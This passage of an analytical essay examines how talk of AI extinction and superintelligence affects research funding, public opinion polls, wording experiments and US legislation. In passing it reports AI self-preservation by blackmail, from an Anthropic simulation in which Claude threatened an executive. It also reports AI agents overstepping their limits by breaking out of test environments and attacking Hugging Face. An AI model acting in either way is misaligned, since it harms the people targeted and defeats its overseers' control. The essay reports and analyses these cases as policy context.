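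The grants are easier to interpret, but there are few of them. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so these decisions may reflect what they thought before the warnings. The figures also come mainly from two foundations and a few well-known organizations, and they don't measure how young researchers choose their topics, which was O'Sullivan's point.

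It is also hard to say which research counts as work on extinction. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared papers on AI safety and AI ethics. Only the safety papers discussed catastrophic risk, while the ethics papers gave much more attention to bias, labour conditions and the environment. But the safety papers also discussed bugs and hidden "backdoors" in models, which are problems for anyone who uses AI today. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed safety research and found that it covers much more than existential risk. If a foundation moves money from ethics to safety, some of it may still go towards preventing ordinary accidents.

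The opposite mistake is also possible. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the narrower definition of safety that the leading AI companies favour, and so counts most research on racial bias as ethics. It acknowledges that this separation of safety from ethics is "partly true by construction". A funder who used this definition and paid only for "safety" would support very little work on racial bias, regardless of what anyone had said about extinction.

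Experts, at least, do not all worry about the same thing. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. If their choices had been spread evenly, 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers that a larger University College London survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, "suggests not".

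Official meetings provide better evidence of crowding out because their time is limited. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, much as a climate summit spends little time on local air pollution. That is a fair defence of the agenda, but it still left at most one of the four round tables for people who wanted to discuss biased policing.

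*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The article adds that the usual choice between extinction and immediate harms neglects poorer countries such as Kenya, which had suffered misinformation campaigns before today's chatbots existed. This neglect does not necessarily mean that either side of the debate has drawn attention away from those countries.

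### Do worries about AI reinforce each other?

Swoboda and colleagues suggest that talk of existential risk may increase attention to other risks, because a catastrophe could happen in many ways. Someone who reads that AI might bring down a power grid has to think about hacking, and may then worry more about the security of her own bank account.

In Study 1, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, about two thirds of their effect on ratings for existential harm. In Study 3, the rise was about half the effect for existential harm and was no longer statistically reliable after adjustment. Reinforcement therefore has slightly more support than crowding out, but none of that support comes from the question about impact.

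Even the rise in Study 1 has another possible explanation. A headline about AI destroying humanity also makes AI sound very powerful, and a more powerful machine can presumably do more harm of every kind. Readers may come to see AI as more powerful without caring more about the people it harms. If so, headlines about AI's benefits should have a similar effect, as long as they make it sound equally powerful. If worry about extinction instead spreads to other risks, cheerful headlines shouldn't make people more worried about bias.

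Participants' answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups in Hoes and Gilardi's statistical analysis, so they were not just expressing a general mood about AI. The two kinds of worry could still rise together, as they may among campaigners. Narayanan thinks safety and ethics campaigners have often helped each other since Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they generally don't want to work together. Both groups can gain from an order that covers both extinction and bias. They would have more reason to compete over a fixed research budget, because the same money can't pay for work on both.

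## Does the wording, or the message, change what the public believes?

Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines in their experiments. Many critics of talk about superhuman AI complain instead that particular words mislead people even in stories that get the facts right. Sinha objects to "hallucination" and "rogue", and Vallor fears that "superhuman" teaches people to think less of themselves. A fair test of this complaint has to vary the wording while keeping the facts the same.

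### An experiment on human-like words

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a test of this kind on *anthropomorphic language*, meaning words that credit a machine with human traits such as thinking, wanting or deciding. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans who had never studied computer science or AI and randomly assigned each of them one of five packets of articles, all seven or eight pages long. They had 815 participants after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

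Two packets explained large language models, the technology behind chatbots, using the same information in different words. One said that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them". Another two packets did the same for recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. The fifth packet, which Hou and colleagues call "Doomsday", contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper story about Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on a simulation in which Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

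Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how far testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. Hou and colleagues turned the answers into 13 measures and reported the results as *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results would be if there were a real effect than if there were none. A factor of 10 is strong evidence of an effect, and a factor of 1/10 is equally strong evidence against one. Hou and colleagues treat anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

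The human-like wording made little or no difference. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of the 13 measures, by factors of about 4 to 9. It was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers.

Sinha, and Nguyen and colleagues, worry that describing AI as an agent with a will of its own lets the company behind it escape blame. Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the user, the company and the AI itself by their responsibility for various accidents, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving wrong information about allergies. People who had read the articles describing AI in human-like terms were no more likely to blame the AI or excuse the company. But a chatbot's mistake is very different from hundreds of agents attacking another company, and the word "rogue" might have more influence on how people read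 a story about such an attack.

There are other reasons not to dismiss the critics yet. Nearly nine in ten participants had already used a chatbot, and they had presumably read for years that AI "thinks" and "learns", so one neutral article may have come too late to change their view of it. The combined results could also have missed very small effects. According to a rough calculation from the published figures, they would probably have shown an effect of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is what Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines produced, but might not have shown an effect of a tenth of a point.

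The evidence is weaker for the chatbot articles alone, where only seven measures clearly favoured "no effect". A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. When Hou and colleagues halved the effect size they expected, only two of the seven measures still clearly favoured "no effect".

The experiment also didn't test "superhuman" or "superintelligence". Both versions of the chatbot packet told readers that a new model performed about as well as PhD students on difficult tests. Hou and colleagues kept such claims about ability constant to isolate the effect of the verbs. Their results count against the idea that saying a machine "thinks" changes opinions quickly, but they don't show what happens when people read that a machine is better than every human.

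### What the warnings changed

The Doomsday packet gave its 97 readers a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (about 37). Their expectations about AI replacing people at work hardly changed. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether people might lose control of AI, the subject closest to the warnings.

This odd result probably arose because Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after the reading, to avoid repetition. One earlier statement was that AI can influence people's opinions and decisions, which is hard to deny. A later one was that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell in all five groups, as we would expect when the statements become more extreme.

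Hou and colleagues compared the answers of people who read the warnings only with those same people's earlier answers. But the packets were assigned at random, so the other groups can also serve as a comparison. The table shows each group's average change on five-point scales, combining the human-like and neutral versions.

| Measure | Warnings | Chatbot articles | Recommendation articles |
|---|---|---|---|
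| Agreement that people may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.72 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.22 | +0.14 |
| Favourable view of AI's effect on society | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.08 |

On this comparison, the warnings seem to have increased fear of losing control. Agreement fell among people who read them by about 0.2 points less than among people who read about chatbots, and by about 0.6 points less than among those who read about recommendation systems. By a rough calculation, the 0.6-point gap is much too big to be chance, but the 0.2-point gap is less certain. The warnings' effect on the other two measures also looks bigger, at about half a point each.

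In the table, the subject of an article also appears to matter more than its wording. People who had read about chatbots ended up nearly 0.4 points more worried about losing control than people who had read about recommendation systems. The difference between human-like and neutral wording was at most 0.12 points.

It is hard to say which part of the warnings had the effect. The packet covered false information and blackmail as well as catastrophe, and its sources included a famous scientist and a leading AI company. Participants gave their final answers in the same session, so the effect may have worn off within days. They had also answered the question about society once before, and some may have guessed that the researchers expected a change.

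Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Those who had read the warnings used more human-like language than before. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor of 2.67 is within the range they treat as inconclusive.

### From worry to action

A person can become more worried about AI without doing anything about it. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore tested which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

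Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. The paper's summary describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", although the detailed results show it last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation. They recommend campaigning about jobs and children, so the results support their strategy. But they had no obvious reason to want the theme of existential risk to fail, because they believe that AI could cause extinction. They hope that campaigns about everyday harms will lead to rules that also protect against catastrophe.

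A bigger problem is that the method produces only a ranking. When people have to choose between messages, one has to come last even if they find all of them persuasive. Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about extinction. In the mental health theme, one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the theme's average, while the other two did about as well as a typical message.

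People's choices in a survey may not predict what they would do, either. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The most popular messages might therefore lead many worried people to retrain but few to take political action.

These results are compatible with Hou and colleagues' experiment. A packet of warnings could lower people's opinion of AI while a message about their children's safety remained a better reason to write to a politician. The ranking also predates the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people struggle to engage with dangers they haven't experienced. If so, extinction may seem less abstract now that AI agents have attacked a real company, and the test would be worth repeating.

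### What people bring to the words

People usually have a picture of AI before they read an article about it, which may be one reason changing the verbs has so little effect. In a study of how people frame AI, Anthis and colleagues identify four difficulties that lead people to rely on familiar frames.

People have to keep up with fast-moving news, talk about AI with colleagues and family who understand it differently, decide who is responsible for its effects, and weigh competing priorities. A ready-made picture of AI helps with all of these. For example, someone who thinks of AI as a tool can decide who is responsible more easily than someone who thinks of it as a kind of coworker, because we generally blame the person who used the tool.

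People may also see the same system differently. An engineer may see an algorithm that chooses what appears on social media as an exciting product, while a teacher may see it as a threat to children's mental health. Anthis and colleagues think policymakers will find it hard to promote nuanced positions when people fall back on the frames they already have.

If they are right, a reader who sees ChatGPT as a tool probably takes "the model thinks" as a figure of speech, and a reader who already suspects that it has a mind may not need the verb to suggest one. But this is only a possible explanation for what Hou and colleagues found. Anthis and colleagues aimed to build a theory, not test one, and they interviewed professionals, who may think about AI quite differently from everyone else. They also describe frames as changing over years, as journalists, companies and the public compete over them.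 A single session can't rule out such slow changes.

### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Several organizations polled Americans about AI in September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and around the time of Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question about human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence by name, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

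| Source | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which is more worrying: people using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents harming it | 52% people, 33% agents |
| Ortutay and Sanders | The speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
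| Mousicos | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| Mousicos | Human control over superintelligent AI, if companies built it | 61% expect little or none |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, similarly reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac's 73% combines the people who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned. If its pollsters had counted only the very concerned, they could have reported, just as accurately, that a minority of Americans strongly feared for human survival. The words "could potentially" also cover small risks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can sensibly be concerned, so the figure doesn't mean that 73% expect a catastrophe.

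Headlines can exaggerate such figures further. Landymore's September article about a Politico poll was titled *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026), which appears to cover the same poll, reports that about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Most people who see a moderate risk in something, such as driving, are not terrified of it.

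Quinnipiac's second question shows why it is useful to make respondents choose between concerns. Most said they were concerned about human survival, but more of them worried about what people would do with AI than about what AI agents would do by themselves. An article that quoted only the 73% figure might lead readers to think that Americans mainly fear AI turning on humans by itself.

### How the choices change the totals

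Pollsters have asked about the speed of AI's development in several ways. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among the rest, 75% chose "too quickly", compared with about 65% in the AP-NORC poll.

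Going by these two polls, concern about speed could have stayed level since February or fallen by ten points, depending on how unsure respondents would have answered if they had had to choose. Neither reading suggests that alarm surged after the summer's break-in and September's warnings. A poll in early May found more concern than either of these polls, at 71% (YouGov, 2026).

Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do and offered four options. Thirty percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The combined 77% is 13 points higher than the share who told AP-NORC in the same month that development was too fast. Some people may think the current speed is about right but still want companies to be more careful. Others may have found slowing down the most reasonable of the four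 options.

The effect on support for a halt seems to be even larger. In a survey by Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it was proven safe. A year later, when respondents could also choose to slow development, fewer than half as many chose to stop it. Many people who accept a pause when a pollster proposes one would probably settle for something milder. That is a more likely explanation than fear of AI falling by half in a year that included the break-in at Hugging Face.

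How a poll defines AI matters too. In March the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) described AI to respondents as technology that lets computers do "tasks that humans typically do", such as creating text and images. Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including strategy and persuasion. A voter could like a program that writes her emails and still oppose building a machine that could outwit any government, so opposing superintelligence doesn't necessarily mean opposing AI.

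### What rules people want

Large majorities tell pollsters that they want governments to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 9% opposed this. About eight in ten AP-NORC respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

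In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters could choose careful AI development to manage the risks or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. Voters agreed much less about who should be in charge: 28% preferred the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, reports similar results. In a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Half wanted to let states regulate AI until Congress passed national rules, another 20% wanted to let them do so indefinitely, and 16% wanted to bar them from doing so. The institute says the preference for binding safety rules persisted when its pollsters framed the questions differently. That is a useful check, although the group chose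 which framings to try.

People can easily agree with a single question about safety because they don't have to give anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made the choice harder. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked them to choose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg could then estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

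People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (roughly 56% to 44%). Their preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong. People rated even the less popular features above the middle of the scale, so most seemed to think almost any regulation was better than none.

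The gap between 56% and 44% is much smaller than the gap between Quinnipiac's 86% and 9%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because 56% is a share of choices rather than of people, and someone who cares about safety might still reject a proposal that put the wrong institution in charge. But a politician who reads only the single-question polls may overestimate how much voters would give up for safety.

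The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and too small in China to distinguish from chance. Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Chinese participants preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules. These differences could matter to anyone who hopes that public opinion will push the United States and China towards a treaty.

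People who thought AI was riskier or less predictable preferred safety more strongly, and whether they were on the political left or right made no difference. If talk of superintelligence makes AI seem riskier, it could increase demand for strict rules. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't test this, though, and naturally cautious people might both see more risk and want more safety without having heard anything about superintelligence.

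### Talk, events or experience?

By the end of September 2026, Americans had many possible reasons to be concerned about AI. The break-in at Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and the president's speech to the United Nations had all been in the news. People were also using AI more, and many were worried about their jobs or data centres near their homes. A poll taken that month can measure their concern but not how much each of these contributed to it.

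People don't always know what has shaped their views on AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota quoted by Ortutay and Sanders, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries. He also brought up the film *The Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and said people relate to it. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher from Utah, regularly uses AI at work and is deeply worried about what it does to children. Her experience, the news and what she has heard from politicians probably all play a part, and it would be hard for her to say how much each one matters.

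Repeating the same question gives better evidence than comparing different ones. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March, so the break-in and the warnings that followed don't seem to have had much effect on this opinion. They may still have made people more afraid for humanity's future, since someone can fear superintelligence and still expect AI to be useful in daily life.

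Personal use doesn't offer a simple explanation either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reports that Americans were using AI more while their views of it got worse. Familiarity may have made people less impressed. But the national totals would look the same if the new users liked AI while everyone else became more hostile to it.

The gap between the parties may be a sign that what politicians say about AI affects what voters believe. In a YouGov poll around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, AP-NORC's figures were about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. Between the two polls, Trump argued against slowing AI down, saying China might gain an advantage. Republicans may have followed his lead, as voters often do. But the two organizations used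 different samples and questions, which may explain part of the gap.

Polls taken just before and just after an unexpected event, such as Coxon's resignation, would help. If a pollster had interviewed one random group the day before his posts and another two days after, the main difference between the groups would have been what they had heard in between. Such a study would still have trouble separating the effect of an event from the effect of talk about it. Most people, for example, knew of the break-in at Hugging Face only through stories about "rogue" agents. To separate the two, researchers need to control the wording, as Hou and colleagues did.

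### Testing the name "superintelligence"

The simplest way to test whether a name changes people's answers is a *split-sample* question. A pollster divides respondents at random and asks both halves the same question, but with "artificial intelligence" in one version and "super intelligence" in the other. Any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the name. With 1,000 people in each half, the pollster could be fairly confident that a five-point difference was real, but a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

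The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey included questions about both "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI. More people thought that technical limits or governments would prevent superhuman AI than expert-level AI, though a majority still expected someone to build superhuman AI. For both kinds, people most wanted international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations to control development, followed by technology companies. Answers about what would happen therefore differed more between the two labels than answers about whom to trust. But the labels described different levels of ability, so the survey can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the ability described.

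A good test of the name would give both halves of the sample the same description of the technology and change only the name. Pollsters could then ask about human survival, safety rules and whether respondents would let the system advise their doctor. If "super intelligence" made people both more afraid of AI and more willing to follow its advice, that would support two of the critics' worries. A second version of the test should leave out the description, since people rarely get one when they hear a name on the news. Some respondents would probably take "super intelligence" to mean ChatGPT, and others a machine that could outwit everyone on Earth.

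## How far has such talk shaped laws and hearings?

In 2026 polls, most Americans wanted strict rules for AI, but by early December Congress hadn't passed any of the main bills to regulate the most powerful systems. Its members had become much more willing to talk about superintelligence and extinction, and some had put such ideas into draft laws. That doesn't prove the talk is changing policy, because a senator can borrow a scientist's phrase to defend a bill she would have written anyway.

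### Three tests

Anyone who claims that talk of superhuman AI changed a law should be able to show three things:

- *Timing*: people were talking this way before officials began work on the law.
- *Wording*: the law, or the official case for it, contains ideas that probably came from the talk. A clause about AI systems escaping their developers is better evidence than a general reference to safety.
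- *No better explanation*: lobbying, an election or a *focusing event* (a sudden, visible incident that moves an issue up the political agenda) doesn't explain the law equally well.

Timing is the easiest test to pass, because every AI law comes after some warning. Turing said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control. The tests can also give different results for different parts of a law, since warnings might put a subject on the agenda while lobbyists decide how strict the rules are.

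### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all 15 hours of testimony to find out how participants understood the technology. She sorted the 21 witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped statements into themes.

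Three ideas came up often: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to protect the country's values and its lead over China. Leach argues that company representatives put these ideas forward and senators took them up. In her view, this made strict regulation seem either hopeless or un-American, and left little time to discuss the harms AI was already doing.

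Her best example concerns cancer. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure it, but that current systems couldn't. Two months later, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, listed "curing cancer" among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification. The timing and wording both fit her argument, although people hoped computers would help cure cancer long before OpenAI existed.

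In some of Leach's other examples, the senator spoke before the industry witness. She presents Senator Cory Booker as using the same metaphor as William Dally of the chip company Nvidia, who told the third hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Booker had used it four months earlier, at the first hearing. Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that reinforced the values of the Chinese Communist Party nearly a year before Rijul Gupta, one of the main industry witnesses Leach cites on the subject, warned against copying China's approach. The senators may have heard these ideas from other people in the industry, or they may already have believed them.

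Leach's own list of witnesses doesn't support her claim that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". It places only eight of the 21 solely in that industry. In her text she counts ten out of sixteen, a total that doesn't match her list, and she reaches ten only by including Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom she classes as both academics and industry figures. Marcus is one of the industry's best-known critics, and Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause.

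She also doesn't report how often each idea came up, and she didn't interview the senators or compare their views before and after the testimony. Her study shows that senators and company heads often spoke about AI in similar ways, but it is much weaker evidence that the companies persuaded the senators.

The hearings also show that a warning can achieve little. Bengio and Stuart Russell both testified at the second hearing, and Blumenthal accepted that "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away. But he said of the pause that both men had publicly supported, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI development to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. Russell had given the senators a reason to expect a rush by estimating that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

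In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that developers of the most powerful models should need a licence, so Leach is a little unfair to conclude that Blumenthal wasn't willing to consider slowing AI down. Altman had suggested a licensing agency at the first hearing, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says OpenAI "openly advocated" licensing at the time. The idea therefore passes the tests of timing and wording quite well. Congress didn't enact it, even though it had sponsors from both parties and the support of the most famous company in the field.

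Companies do much of their persuading away from hearings, so transcripts can't show what lobbyists said in private or who paid for the research a senator quoted. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry might influence American regulation. Fifteen said companies help set the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academics. The experts mostly feared that companies would end up with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. The interviews collected opinions and did not measure the companies' influence.

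### Bletchley

Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety is a clearer case of talk affecting what a government did. That May, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three men then signed the statement about extinction, and two weeks after the meeting Sunak announced the summit, although no AI disaster had forced him to act. In a speech that October, he quoted the statement and said that, in the most extreme case, humanity might lose control of a "super intelligence".

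He also hoped to make Britain a centre of the AI industry, which would have been a reason to hold a summit but doesn't explain why he held one about safety. Lobbying is harder to rule out, because the company heads who gave the warning also met the prime minister.

At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It didn't mention extinction, and it wasn't binding. According to CSIS, later international meetings turned from safety to "sovereignty, investment, and adoption".

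### California and New York

Warnings about catastrophe have had more lasting effects in state law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about the most powerful AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts to propose a policy, and in September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI.

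*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

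New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill originally used the term "critical harm", defined as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both state laws require the harm to come from a "single incident".

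SB 53 passes the three tests fairly well. Legislators began work on SB 1047 after the warnings of 2023, and the clause about evading control plainly reflects the fear of losing control of AI. An official analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 1047 as an attempt to prevent "potential catastrophic harms that many experts have warned of". No focusing event explains the law better, since no AI system had caused a catastrophe like those in the definition.

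Advocacy groups certainly lobbied for SB 53, and an analysis by the California Legislature names three of them as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. But groups that campaign for AI safety are one way warnings reach legislators, so their involvement isn't a rival explanation to the warnings. It would be if the source had been OpenAI or Google.

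Opposition to SB 1047 better explains why the later law, SB 53, is so mild. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators had begun to focus more on transparency and less on making companies liable for harm, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The Assembly's analysis calls this "a very light-touch approach".

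Neither state wrote extinction into its definition. Fifty-one serious injuries would be a terrible accident, but far short of extinction. Legislators chose a threshold that a court could measure, so an argument about human extinction led to something closer to an industrial safety law, and people who think superintelligence is a fantasy could support most of it.

The definitions leave out much present harm. Suppose criminals used AI to steal $100,000 each from 20,000 pensioners in separate frauds. The losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. Other laws already cover fraud, so the omission doesn't prove that legislators had stopped caring about it, but a law on catastrophic risk is no substitute for enforcing those other laws.

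### Three bills in Congress

Attitudes in Washington changed well before the laws did. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Trump administration officials had dismissed fears about AI and national security for months, but some then began to take them seriously. The announcement is hard to classify as either talk or an event, because the company was describing its own product, but the product existed.

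Congress then produced many bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. By December there were three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a post in the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, but none had passed.

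| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who would check the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over releases | The government could block dangerous models | Developers would need approval for each advanced model | The Commerce Secretary could block dangerous models |

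The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act had probably settled most of it before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, although its appearance on July 23, less than two weeks after the break-in, makes it look like a response. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) explains that the sponsors had developed the bill as part of a larger plan, the Great American AI Act.

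Their reasons were also rather ordinary. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte's hope that the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", and reports that the sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. California and New York had already acted, so warnings may have contributed to the federal bill mainly through those states' laws. The larger plan defines catastrophic risk much as the states do, though FPF points out that the plan's draft didn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

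Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, uses much more dramatic language. In September, a few days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about the "existential threat to humankind" for years. He also described developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and called this "science fiction come to life".

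Schiff's essay shows that he had heard the warnings for years, but that they hadn't been enough to produce a licensing bill. The agents' attack and that week's warnings may have made one seem urgent. The bill's central idea may also have another explanation, since Hashim and colleagues think its approval system would in effect write into law what the Trump administration was already doing.

The SAFE AI Act contains the clearest trace of recent warnings. The draft would let the regulator require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the regulator could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The open letter that AI company employees published in July had asked for ways to pace that kind of work. Laws rarely aim to limit how fast a product improves, and the sponsors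 probably would not have thought of it without hearing from people who fear runaway self-improvement.

The sponsors gave other reasons too. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains about companies whose models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer cites both "recent AI incidents" and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". The attack on Hugging Face probably better explains the parts of the bill that would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for what their models do to other people. It doesn't explain a speed limit, because the agents involved weren't improving themselves.

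The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. So far, the warnings seem to have influenced what some members of Congress propose much more than what companies have to do.

### Sanders's ban on superintelligence

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency" and called for a ban on superintelligence. The speech changed no law, since only the president can formally declare such an emergency, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to impose the ban, and it hadn't moved since reaching the Senate Commerce Committee.

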